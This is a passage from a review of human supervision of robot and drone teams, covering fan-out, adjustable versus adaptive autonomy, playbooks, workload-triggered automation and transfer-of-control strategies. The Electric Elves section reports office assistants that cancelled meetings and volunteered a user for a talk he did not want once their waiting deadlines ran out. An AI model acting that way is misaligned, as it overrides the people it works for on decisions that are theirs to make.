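People in the maze did better than predicted, but recent experiments have found that the usual fan-out models overestimate how many robots one person can handle. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue that neglect time conflates how long the robot can manage alone with how long the human thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper bound on fan-out. The further the human's estimate is from that ability, the further the achieved fan-out falls below the bound.

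Suppose a drone can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help. A nervous coordinator who checks each drone every 45 seconds can handle only 45/15 + 1 = 4 drones. An overconfident one who returns after three minutes finds that the drones have been stuck for 90 seconds. Both coordinators have poorly calibrated trust, and better drones would not help the nervous one until he or she learned to leave them alone for longer.

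In their study, the two most common older models overestimated the fan-out, and the new one was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a different test environment. Perkins's doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), extended the model to commands given to whole groups. Such commands allowed larger teams, but operators were less able to observe and direct individual members.

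The earlier paper *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reached the opposite conclusion about the formula. Using mathematics and simulation, it found that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. Both findings can be true if the simulated supervisor attended to robots more efficiently than people do. The people in the maze did better than expected because they reorganised the task.

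### Experiment 3: robots that change their own behaviour

In the third experiment, a game of tag, eleven people each managed three robots chasing three opponents through a maze. A tag counted only if two robots were close to the same opponent at the same time. At random moments Tetris replaced the display, so that the operator could neither watch nor command the robots.

Goodrich and colleagues use "adjustable autonomy" to mean adaptable automation, where the operator changes the level of autonomy, and "adaptive autonomy" to mean adaptive automation, where the robot changes it. The five modes combined the two in different ways.

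| Mode | What the operator could order | What the robots did unasked | What people tended to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct steering only | Nothing | Spread the robots out and drove opponents towards a teammate |
| 2 | Wandering, or following the nearest opponent | Freed themselves if stuck while following | Set every robot wandering, then ordered one to follow when it came close |
| 3 | Wandering or following | Wandered when idle, followed opponents they met, freed themselves | Waited for a robot to start following, then guided another to help |
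| 4 | Wandering, following, or moving the whole team | Followed opponents and freed themselves, but stopped after a team move | Much the same as in mode 3; very few moved the whole team |
| 5 | Wandering, following, or moving the whole team | Wandered when idle, followed opponents they met, freed themselves, and chose a new behaviour after a team move | Much the same as in mode 3, but more people moved the whole team |

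The researchers recorded how often at least one robot was within sonar range of an opponent, both while the operator was attending to the robots and while the operator was playing Tetris. Over both periods combined, modes 3 and 5 did best, followed by modes 2 and 4, and direct steering came last. Games also tended to finish sooner when both the operators and the robots could change the robots' behaviour.

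The robots made more contacts in mode 3 than in mode 5 while the operator was attending to them, but many more in mode 5 while the operator was playing Tetris. Goodrich and colleagues infer that people in mode 5 used their attention to plan for the team, and that the plans still worked when they had to look away. A supervisor who expects long radio calls would prefer mode 5, despite its lower output at other times.

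The few people who used mode 4's team command did well until Tetris interrupted them, after which the robots finished their move and stood still. Mode 4 added the team command but also lacked mode 3's automatic wandering, so comparing the two modes doesn't show that the command itself caused the disappointing result. Being near an opponent also didn't guarantee a tag, because a tag took two robots.

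### Experiment 4: planning with costs and times

In the last experiment, 30 people planned a mission for three robots that had to cross dangerous ground and reach three places together or in a set order. The robots couldn't stop on the way. For each robot, software found the feasible paths and the range of arrival times each allowed. It also gave every option a score that rose with the robot's exposure to danger. Where several paths led to the same arrival time, the software kept only the one with the lowest score.

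Participants chose a plan through one of four displays:

- a graph of each robot's cost against its arrival time;
- a map on which they could alter one robot's path while the software adjusted the others;
- a list of feasible arrival times;
- bars showing the cost to each robot and to the team, which they could drag up or down.

The map produced significantly worse plans than the other three displays and took more work, as measured by mouse clicks and a standard workload questionnaire. It was faster when some regions were off limits, but otherwise the displays did not differ significantly in speed.

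The list, graph and bars may have beaten the map because the software always filled in the lowest-cost paths with those displays, whereas people using the map could replace them with worse ones. This seems more likely than that the displays helped by showing people the cost on which the researchers judged them, since the list of arrival times showed no costs and still beat the map.

The result therefore depends on the software having the right costs. If a drone's route passes over a campsite that is missing from the software's data, a coordinator who sees only arrival times cannot tell. Goodrich and colleagues conclude that managing a group may mean setting the terms on which the robots coordinate rather than how each one behaves, but they would keep all four kinds of information available.

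### Predicting a whole mission

A single fan-out number also can't tell a designer what happens as the team grows, or whether better software is worth the money. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, replaced average times with samples of what people and vehicles actually did. Their model draws on four kinds of sample:

- how a vehicle's situation changes while the operator attends to it;
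- how it changes during neglect;
- how long the operator takes to turn to another vehicle;
- which vehicle the operator picks.

The model then simulates a mission step by step. It draws a switching time, picks a vehicle, draws a period of attention and then a period of neglect for that vehicle, and repeats the cycle. At every step it favours samples from a similar situation and a similar moment in the mission, because people behave differently in the last minute than in the first. The prediction is the average of 5,000 simulated missions.

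To test it, the researchers had 64 people direct teams of two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles that fetched objects from a building. After eight minutes the building exploded, destroying any vehicles still inside. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a US city on a map, which stood in for identifying something in a camera image. Some participants had software that suggested two possible cities and was right 70 to 75 percent of the time. Some had vehicles that chose their own destinations unless the operator overruled them within 15 seconds. Others had both aids or neither.

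People collected more objects with each increase in team size up to six vehicles, but not significantly more with eight. They also lost more vehicles as the team grew. As with the simulated combat aircraft, the best team may be smaller than the largest one an operator can handle.

The researchers built the model only from data on people who had neither aid, then edited the samples to predict each aid's effect. They had found separately that the city software saved about five seconds, so they shortened the searches accordingly. For the self-directed vehicles, they cut off idle periods at 15 seconds and inserted a new journey. They also scaled the results to correct for errors the model had made on the unaided teams.

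Most predictions fell within the 95 percent confidence intervals of the observed averages. An important exception was that the model predicted operators would lose fewer vehicles in two-vehicle teams with self-directed vehicles, but they lost more. The researchers suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that people trusted the vehicles to get out in time. With both aids, the model slightly overestimated performance for every team size.

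These errors are to be expected, because the method assumes that people will behave as before when they get new automation. The model also requires independent vehicles that the operator handles one at a time, so it could not have predicted the zone defense. It is best suited to modest changes to a system already in use.

### Choosing which robot to help next

If most waiting comes from problems that nobody notices, software can help by telling the operator when to look. Simple alarms do this badly because they go off whenever a robot slows down, even if it would soon recover by itself. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to ask only when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person could probably help. The training, on 134 simulated missions, rewarded the robot for exploring new ground and for requests that led to useful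 help, and penalised it for requesting help it turned out not to need.

Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they checked its identifications of objects. Each did three ten-minute sessions.

| | No alerts | Alarm based on fixed thresholds | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
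| Alerts followed by useful help | Not applicable | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned requests did better on every measure in the table, and the differences were statistically significant. Trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Most participants were novices. The experiment used only one robot, and Jiang and colleagues leave the case of several robots needing attention at once to future work.

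Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, address that competition, though for office software rather than vehicles. In their model, several AI agents each lack one piece of information, and each can search old records for it or ask the one person they all share. They proved that if questions are ranked by urgency and the highest is answered first, no score computed from each task separately can always pick the right question.

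Their example has three tasks. Task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75 percent chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10 percent chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. Task C is less urgent still, but only the person can resolve it. With C added, the person should answer B first and let A's agent search, because that agent will probably find the answer and leave the person free for C. Answering A first would raise the total penalty by about 4 percent.

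Wang and colleagues' remedy is to calculate, for each pair of tasks, how much the combined penalty rises when the two share one person instead of each having its own. Suppose the person is available half the time, and two tasks that only the person can resolve carry penalties of 4 and 1 for each period of delay. The person should answer the first task first. The second then waits two extra periods on average, which adds 2 to the combined penalty. Adding up these increases gives a good estimate of the penalty for any decision. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the method came within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible penalty on average, and its penalties were 18 to 31 percent lower than those of three simple rules for when to ask.

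They also found that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than one that is stuck, because it can keep working while it waits. The number of interruptions is therefore a poor measure of such a system. The approach should suit drones that can sometimes solve their own problems, but it needs extending first. In the model, every answer is correct and takes the same time, while a drone's question may take five seconds or five minutes to answer, and the drone's battery runs down in the meantime.

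Earlier research was about robots from the start. In 2022, Dahiya and colleagues modelled the problem as a "restless bandit", a set of processes that keep changing whether or not anyone attends to them. Each robot gets a number, the Whittle index, that measures how much it would benefit from attention at that moment, and the operator helps the robots with the highest numbers. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that this rule was nearly optimal in simulation. This is consistent with the small loss in Wang and colleagues' example. Scoring robots separately can work well even when it is wrong in principle. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (2022) considered a supervisor who has to travel to each failed robot, so the order of visits also affects the walking distance.

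All these rules work only if the operator looks where the software directs them. *Attune* (2026) presents a tool that records people's gaze while they watch several robots, then asks them what drew their eyes each time. Gaze patterns varied between people, so an alert that works for one supervisor may not work for another.

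## Who should change the level, the operator or the system: RoboFlag and its successors

The tag game at Brigham Young University suggested that a team does better when both the operator and the robots can change what the robots are doing. Researchers disagree about whether the operator or the robots should decide when to raise or lower the level of automation.

The case for letting the operator change the level starts from how people manage other people. A mountain rescue coordinator might tell an experienced volunteer to search the wood, but give a newcomer a route, a list of places to check and a time to be back. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, argues that supervisors of military robots should be able to do the same, giving detailed or loose instructions depending on the job and on what the robots can do, while staying responsible for the result. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in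 *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, expected this flexibility to improve situation awareness, balance the operator's workload and help people use automation more accurately. An operator who sets the level also knows that it has changed. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, warned that if a system changes the level without the user's approval or knowledge, its unpredictability may outweigh the benefits of the automation.

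Advocates of adaptive automation reply that choosing a level gives a busy operator one more task. Overloaded people may not realise that they need help. A coordinator who misses a drone's change of course doesn't know they missed it, but software can record that nobody responded.

The two camps overlap. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman joined Miller in arguing for delegation, was one of the "colleagues" in Freedy's group, and led one of the main experiments on automatic changes.

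### How a playbook works

Miller's model comes from team sports. A coach calls a play by name, and players who have practised it know roughly what to do and work out the details themselves. For robots, a play is a named group behaviour that a supervisor calls and the vehicles carry out. Miller distinguishes five ways to delegate, shown here with examples from the drone search.

| What the supervisor gives | Example | What the vehicles must do |
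|---|---|---|
| A goal | "Get the whole wood searched by nine o'clock" | Achieve it by any available means, or report that they can't |
| A plan | "Sweep uphill from the stream, then search the ridge" | Follow the plan whatever it turns up, or report that they can't |
| Something to avoid | "Keep out of the quarry" | Avoid it, or report that they can't |
| Something to include | "Photograph the hut on the way" | Include it, or report that they can't |
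| Priorities | "Speed matters more than saving batteries" | Use the priorities to choose between options |

With the company Honeywell, Miller's group built a prototype playbook for planning missions by uninhabited combat aircraft. An attack on an airfield would go through six steps, the last of which belongs to the wider design:

1. The operator chooses "Airfield Denial" from three types of mission.
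2. The software looks up the play in a *shared task model*, which breaks each play into smaller tasks. This play consists of flying in, attacking and flying out, and may include an attack on air defences.
3. The operator marks the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map.
4. The operator can stop there or go into more detail, for instance by picking particular aircraft or telling them to fly in formation.
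5. The operator presses "Finish Plan". Planning software fills in whatever the operator left open and checks that the plan is feasible. If the target is too far away for the fuel on board, it reports the problem.
6. During the flight, another program makes small adjustments and passes instructions to the software that controls each aircraft.

An operator could get a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, but the prototype only handled planning before take-off. Calling plays for aircraft already in the air is harder because the software has to work out which steps no longer apply, such as take-off for an aircraft that is circling nearby.

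A play can also combine several levels of automation. In an example from *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, the supervisor calls a play to photograph a target. The software needs approval for its choice of aircraft, can choose on its own how to fly to the target, and may only recommend how to take the picture. Combining levels answers the objection that no single level suits a whole mission, but it also gives the supervisor more settings to choose and remember.

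### RoboFlag: plays, waypoints or both

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested a simple playbook with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. One person supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Operators could send robots to waypoints by hand, call automated plays, or do both, depending on the experiment.

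In the first experiment, the operator couldn't predict whether the opposing team would attack or defend. The playbook interface raised the success rate and shortened the missions. In the second, operators did best when they could use both plays and waypoints, although they reported a slightly higher workload.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces. Some were flexible, while others restricted the kinds of orders an operator could give, or whether an order went to one robot or several. The flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight robots.

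A likely reason is that the operator has to spend time choosing how to give each robot its order. Suppose each robot needs a new order every 30 seconds, and the operator takes three seconds to decide between a play and waypoints. With four robots, these decisions take 12 of every 30 seconds. With eight they take 24, which leaves six seconds to give eight orders and watch the opponents. An operator that busy might do just as well with only one kind of order.

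Advocates of adaptive automation had predicted this drawback, and it appeared at the team size where operators would most welcome help. The experiments show that operators of small teams benefit from having a choice. But RoboFlag had no condition in which the software chose the level, so it couldn't test whether software would choose better for large teams.

### Help for operators who miss things

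*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested automatic changes. Sixteen people each supervised one simulated aircraft and one simulated ground vehicle on five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets in the aircraft's pictures, helped the ground vehicle whenever it stopped, answered radio calls, and pressed a key when they noticed that a map symbol had moved. They also answered questions about the situation, such as whether a given sector contained enemy troops.

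In an earlier test with the same simulation, people noticed only 35 percent of the moves in the map task while they were busy with the aircraft, and only 13 percent when the ground vehicle's status bar was flashing.

The main experiment compared three conditions. In one, participants had no aid. In another, software took over target identification halfway through every mission. In the third, adaptive condition, the software took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four moves. Each participant did four missions in each condition, two with easy radio traffic and two with hard.

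| | No aid | Aid in every mission | Aid triggered by missed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of aid improved on no aid in every row. People noticed significantly more moves with the triggered aid than with the constant one, and reported significantly less workload. Their answers to the situation awareness questions did not differ significantly between the two aids, but each mission had only two questions in its second half, so a modest improvement would have been hard to detect.

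The advantage of triggered over constant aid is difficult to explain, because the two conditions were nearly identical in practice. Under the harder radio traffic, every participant fell below the threshold and got the aid. Under the easier traffic, three people did without it the first time and one the second time. So in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, participants got the same aid at the same moment as in the constant condition. The results also held when the researchers excluded the people who had not needed help. A better match between help and need therefore cannot explain most of the difference, which may have been due to chance.

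Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser also argued that the trigger evened out differences between people. The three who did not receive the aid had noticed more moves in the first half than the other 13, but the two groups did about equally well in the second. Constant aid might have helped the weaker group just as much. With only four moves to notice in each half, some of the three had probably also been lucky in the first half.

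The experiment shows that automating one task can help an overloaded person with others. It provides little evidence about switching automation on and off during a long mission, because the aid could come on only once and then stayed on. Participants also could not ask for the aid, so the experiment did not compare activation by the system with activation by the operator.

### What should trigger a change

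The simplest trigger to understand is an event in the mission. For instance, an aircraft might switch on all its defences as soon as a certain kind of attack begins. But the rule applies whether the operator is coping or overwhelmed. A model that predicts when operators will struggle has a similar fault if it treats everyone alike. Performance and bodily signals can vary with the individual, but the system has to interpret them correctly.

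Even a fairly accurate system will raise many false alarms if overload is uncommon. Suppose a coordinator is overloaded for ten minutes out of every 100, and the software judges each minute correctly 90 percent of the time. It will recognise nine of the ten overloaded minutes. It will also misjudge nine of the other 90, so half of its 18 alarms will be false. After a false alarm, the software takes over work that the coordinator was managing well, and the coordinator then has to find out what it has done.

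The obvious remedy is to wait for more evidence before switching. *SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020) describes a system that does this with bodily signals. Sensors record the operator's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, use these recordings to estimate workload every five seconds. Another network predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the operator will perform a minute later.

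SAHRTA automates the tasks that the operator isn't currently doing if three estimates in a row indicate overload, or if predicted performance falls below 0.70. It hands tasks back after three estimates of underload in a row, or when predicted performance rises above 0.85. If 0.70 were the threshold for both, a prediction that wavered between 0.69 and 0.71 would keep switching the automation on and off. Heard and colleagues cite a warning about this "yo-yo effect", which can itself increase workload. But a system that checked only every five minutes could leave someone overloaded for that long.

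The three-estimate rule gives less protection than it seems to. Each estimate uses 30 seconds of recordings, so three in a row share 20 seconds of data. One burst of loud talking could raise all three.

SAHRTA can also change how the operator and the machine communicate. If an alarm sounds while the operator is talking on the radio, a visual alarm would help but more automation may not, because the problem is having to listen and talk at once. Heard and colleagues therefore estimate several kinds of workload separately, including mental effort, hearing and speech.

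In a test of SAHRTA, 18 people looked after one simulated aircraft, walking between separate screens for its four tasks. Ten people had no adaptation. The other eight each tried the full system and a version with only one of its two kinds of adaptation, either automating tasks or changing how people communicated. During the busiest periods, the average performance score was 0.56 with no adaptation, 0.77 with only task automation, 0.72 with only communication changes, and 0.66 with both. Only the 0.56 and 0.72 scores are directly comparable, because automating a task also changed which tasks counted towards the score.

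The full system did worse than either half. During the busiest periods, it also did worse than no adaptation on one task, keeping fuel tanks at the right level (61 percent of the time in range, against 68). With so few participants, these differences may not mean much. Still, letting participants speak a radio setting instead of walking over to enter it seems to have helped about as much as automating tasks. SAHRTA's designers have not yet shown that it helps with a team of vehicles, and its operators could not set the level themselves.

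Lim, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive ground control system of muliple-UAV operators in a simulated environment*, studied people supervising several drones. Pupil size and gaze both suggested a lower workload with an adaptive control station, and participants liked the station.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), an analysis of people working with robot swarms in emergencies, points out that operators often can't see why control has shifted or how the system has interpreted data from their bodies. Models trained on neurotypical people may misread others. An employer might also use this data to decide who is fit for duty or gets promoted. An operator who suspects this has a reason to distrust the sensors even if the automation works well. An explanation on the screen wouldn't remove that worry, so the analysis also calls for strict limits on how organisations use the data.

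### The US Air Force experiments

The US Air Force Research Laboratory ran a series of experiments on these questions between 2008 and 2013, using a simulation of several uninhabited aircraft. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises the results.

In one experiment, operators assigned new jobs to aircraft and then rerouted the aircraft, with either a high or a low level of automation for each task. They worked faster when the two tasks had similar levels than when one was high and the other low. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this partly to *mode errors*, in which an operator acts on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. Frequent small adjustments could therefore cancel out the benefit of automation, whether the operator or the system makes them.

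The laboratory's first adaptive system monitored performance on five types of task and adjusted the automation of one, image analysis. People did better with it than with a fixed level, and preferred it. But the system raised the level of automation more often than it lowered it. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that the automation's help tended to improve performance at high levels, which made the threshold for lowering the level harder to meet. The system therefore tended to keep people at high levels, where they are more likely to become complacent.

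The researchers then changed the rules so that the system lowered the level more readily than it raised it. People still analysed images faster and more accurately than with a fixed level, and they spent more of the time at lower levels.

The next experiment raised a doubt about basing the level of automation on performance. The level depended on performance for one group of participants and changed at set times for the other. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, which had 24 people in total. Perhaps any change of level makes people more alert, in which case a timer would be enough. But the experiment was too small to rule out an advantage for the performance trigger, and the group with that trigger also had significantly more changes. Ruff and Calhoun recommend a follow-up that pairs participants, so that one person's performance sets the timing of the changes for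 both.

The laboratory also compared operator-set and system-set levels directly. In some trials, participants could change the automation of image analysis whenever they liked. In others, the system changed it according to their performance. When participants set the level, they were slightly better at a separate task of noticing changes but took slightly longer to analyse images.

These results partly support both sides. Choosing the level seems to have kept people more alert, but it also took time. Both differences were small, so neither is a strong reason to prefer one arrangement, and the experiment varied the automation of only one task. Still, it is the only one of the experiments so far to compare the two arrangements directly.

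| Experiment | Could the operator change the level? | Could the system change it? |
|---|---|---|
| RoboFlag | Yes, with the flexible interfaces | No |
| Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser | No | Yes, once per mission |
| SAHRTA | No | Yes |
| Ruff and Calhoun: performance against fixed levels or a timer | No | Yes |
| Ruff and Calhoun: direct comparison | Yes, in some trials | Yes, in the other trials |

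In the direct comparison, highly extraverted participants also tended to choose management by exception, the highest level available, while less extraverted participants tended to choose management by consent. These preferences are unrelated to the software's reliability, so letting operators choose the level doesn't guarantee calibrated trust.

Better controls can make choosing a level less of a burden. The same programme supported work on FLEX-IT, an interface that lets an operator move between flying by hand and calling a play aloud. At an intermediate level, the operator uses the stick and throttle to bend a line on the map, which the aircraft then follows. Drawing a path typically took less than a minute, and the researchers estimated that it would take 90 percent less attention than flying the same path by hand. A coordinator could use the time saved to look at the other drones. Nineteen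 drone operators who tried a demonstration of FLEX-IT found it promising.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Operators can also decide before the mission when the software may change the level. They then have time to think about the choice, and the changes are less likely to surprise them.

Freedy and colleagues proposed a mixture of this kind in 2007. Operators would plan in as much or as little detail as they wanted, while the software could switch automation on or off in response to events or the operator's performance. An on-screen assistant would suggest what to do next, and the operator could turn it off. The paper describes the design, with experiments planned for later.

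IMPACT, a control station that US military researchers developed in the following decade, combined plays with a list of tasks. The screen showed one queue of tasks for the person and another for the software, and the operator could move tasks between them. A *working agreement* set out which tasks the software could take and under what conditions. For example, a drone coordinator might agree that the software can send drones home to recharge whenever three other requests are waiting.

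The queues also make mistakes easier to spot. If the software wrongly classifies the coordinator as overloaded, the tasks it has taken appear in its queue, and the coordinator can take them back. But an agreement covers only the situations that someone anticipated, and a busy operator may not look at the queue. In 2016, IMPACT's designers were still planning the experiments that would show whether the task list helped.

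### Learned rules and language models

More recent systems learn from simulated missions when to change the level. Yuan, Wang and colleagues trained one for teams of several people and robots that monitor pollution, in *Adaptive Task Allocation in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2024). A robot can photograph a site alone or with a person guiding it, so reassigning the work can also change the robot's level of autonomy.

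Their system makes an initial assignment based on what each person and robot can do. At every later step, it uses one learned rule to determine whether to reassign anything and, if so, a second to determine how. Separate components compensate for unreliable measurements of fatigue and delayed reports from the field.

To discourage rapid switching, training deducts 0.4 × *F*/*T* from the first rule's reward, where *F* is the number of reassignments and *T* the number of steps. A rule that reassigns work 50 times in 100 steps loses 0.2, and one that reassigns it five times loses 0.02. The second rule loses reward for making large changes. This method doesn't require anyone to choose a threshold for overload, but someone must still decide how heavily to penalise switching. That number does not measure how confusing a particular change would be to the person affected.

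Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues (2025) report in *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* that the system of Yuan and colleagues outperformed fixed levels of autonomy. The early Air Force experiments made the same comparison, which doesn't show whether people could have chosen the changes in level better than the system did.

Erdogan and colleagues' own system leaves the choice of level to the operator. Two robot arms take apart an electric car battery, and the operator types what to remove. Several runs of a language model each propose an order of work. Another run checks the proposals, and a conventional program rejects any object the cameras haven't detected. The operator can edit the plan, change the goal partway through or take control at any time.

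This resembles a playbook without a fixed list of plays. Miller wanted supervisors and machines to share a language for tasks, and ordinary sentences are easier to learn than menus. But a play written and tested in advance behaves more predictably than a plan composed on the spot, so the extra checks are necessary. For a drone search, a program could more easily check that a plan avoids the quarry than that it is a sensible way to find a missing walker.

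Other designs give the language model more authority. *Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation* (2025) proposes a model that monitors a swarm and chooses how to organise it, for example under central control or in a hierarchy, while the operator sets the objectives and receives recommendations. If the model reorganised the swarm during a search, the coordinator would need to know which drones now controlled which others, so the risk of surprise is at least as great as with the older systems.

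Pilots who discussed a language-model assistant in *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) were wary of handing over that much. The assistant helps the pilot of a single aircraft and adapts its guidance to signs of the pilot's mental state. One participant wanted it to monitor and notify but leave the pilot in command, and feared that people who got used to its decisions would react more slowly. The experts interviewed also wanted pilots to keep control of critical decisions. One thought that in a military helicopter the assistant should give only mission-critical information during combat manoeuvres or landings. Another thought it could offer more frequent cues in a leisure aircraft.

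It is hard to tell from this newer research which approach is ahead. In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots that use language models and found most of the research exploratory, with widely differing set-ups and measures. They also noted that earlier reviews had often overlooked levels of autonomy.

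Designers still build systems in which the operator sets the level. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, shown as miniatures on a virtual table. A pilot could fly one drone by hand, edit its route or leave it on automatic, while the others carried on by themselves. An early version automatically zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it. Pilots could take control faster but lost track of the rest of the mission, so the researchers replaced the zooming and following with a gentler movement of the view.

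The pilots could manage five to ten drones while keeping their situation awareness. With more, they increasingly waited for alerts and dealt with problems as they arose. As in RoboFlag, a choice of levels was less useful once the team was too large for the operator to think ahead.

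## When a team should stop waiting for a human decision: Electric Elves and assembly robots

An operator who is busy with one drone may answer another drone's request late or not at all. The second drone must keep waiting or decide for itself, while other vehicles may be waiting for it. Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this problem in 2000 with software for running an office.

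The Electric Elves system gave each member of a research group a software assistant called Friday. It could reschedule meetings, offer its user as a speaker, order lunch and post the user's location on a web page. Its most frequent and most difficult decision was whether the user would reach a meeting on time. Users had better information about their own plans than Friday did, but constant questions disrupted their work.

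Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe what went wrong with the first version. Friday learned from its user's past choices what to do and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday made the decision itself. That led to new failures:

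- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had drawn too broad a rule from a few examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

Waiting for a human decision is more disruptive in a team, because one vehicle's delay affects the others. Suppose drones 1 and 2 are sweeping a wood side by side, and drone 2 stops to ask the mountain rescue coordinator about a warm patch. Drone 1 must stop too, or carry on alone and leave a gap in the search. Earlier methods compared the machine's judgment with the human's, gave the decision to one of them, and did not transfer it again. Scerri and colleagues objected that these methods ignored the effects on the rest of the team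 and didn't plan for a human who failed to answer.

### Planning more than one handover

They proposed that the software plan a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a sequence of actions that either hand the decision to somebody or change the arrangements with the rest of the team, usually by postponing what they were going to do together. The sequence ends as soon as whoever has control makes the decision.

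| Strategy | What drone 2 does about the warm patch |
|---|---|
| Act | Descends at once |
| Ask | Asks the coordinator and waits as long as it takes |
| Ask, then act | Asks, and descends if no answer comes within five minutes |
| Ask, postpone, ask, then act | Asks; after five minutes sends drone 1 to search elsewhere for a while; goes on asking; finally descends |

"Ask" corresponds to management by consent, and "ask, then act" closely resembles management by exception. But here the software chooses a strategy for each decision, so the same drone might wait indefinitely in one case and for only two minutes in another.

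To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate each one's expected utility. They take the quality of the decision, subtract the cost of waiting for it, and average over the times at which an answer might arrive. Without postponements, this is

expected utility = ∫ *p*(*t*) [*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*,

where *p*(*t*) describes how likely a decision is at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the quality of a decision made then, and *W*(*t*) is the total cost of waiting until then.

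Suppose the coordinator's decision about the warm patch is worth 10 points and the software's is worth 6, because the software mistakes more sheep for people. The team loses 0.5 points for each minute it waits. The coordinator takes five minutes to answer on average, and the times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of an answer in the next minute is the same however long the drone has already waited. Asking is worth 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 points, so drone 2 should ask. If the coordinator takes 12 minutes on average, asking is worth only 4 points, and the drone should act at once. The two options are equal at an average of eight minutes.

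It might seem safer to ask but set a deadline. In this simple model, it never is. Let *q* be the chance that the coordinator has not answered by the deadline. With a five-minute average, the deadline shortens the average wait from 5 minutes to 5(1 − *q*), and the expected utility is

10(1 − *q*) + 6*q* − 0.5 × 5(1 − *q*) = 7.5(1 − *q*) + 6*q*.

This is a weighted average of 7.5, the value of waiting indefinitely, and 6, the value of acting at once, so it cannot be higher than 7.5. A five-minute deadline gives about 6.9, which is worse than waiting indefinitely. For the coordinator who averages 12 minutes, it gives about 5.3, which is worse than acting without asking.

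This is because silence gives the drone no new information about when an answer will come. After five minutes without one, the expected wait is still another five minutes, and each minute of delay does the same harm, so if asking was right at the start, waiting is still right. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if the harm per minute does not increase and the chance of an answer stays constant, a machine that was right to hand over control should not take it back.

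### When a deadline pays

In practice, each extra minute of delay often does more harm than the one before. A drone that hovers for two minutes loses little, but one that hovers for 20 may not have enough battery to finish its sweep. Suppose waiting *t* minutes loses 0.05*t*² points in total, which is 5 points after ten minutes and 20 points after 20. With the faster coordinator, waiting indefinitely is still worth 7.5 on average, because the smaller losses from the many short waits offset the larger losses from the few long ones.

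A deadline prevents long waits. Answers arrive at a rate of 0.2 a minute and improve the decision by 4 points, so waiting gains 0.8 points a minute on average. After *t* minutes, the penalty for waiting is growing by 0.1*t* points a minute, which exceeds the gain once *t* passes eight. A drone that asks, waits up to eight minutes for an answer and then acts gets 8.0 points on average, compared with 7.5 for waiting without a deadline and 6 for acting at once.

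A deadline also helps if the human may be unreachable, for instance because the link has failed. Suppose the team again loses a steady 0.5 points for each minute it waits, but there is now a one in ten chance that the coordinator never received the question. The team could lose any number of points by waiting indefinitely, and each minute without an answer makes it more likely that none is coming. The best deadline is a little over eight minutes, which gives an average of about 6.7 points, still better than acting at once.

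The other way to limit the cost of waiting is to postpone the joint action. Suppose again that the cost accelerates, and that after eight minutes drone 2 can send drone 1 to do something useful elsewhere, which resets the cost of waiting to its initial rate. At that point, acting is worth 6 points and starting the eight-minute wait again is worth 8, so any postponement that costs less than 2 points is worth making. If the cost per minute were constant, postponing would gain nothing, because it would not reduce the cost of the next minute.

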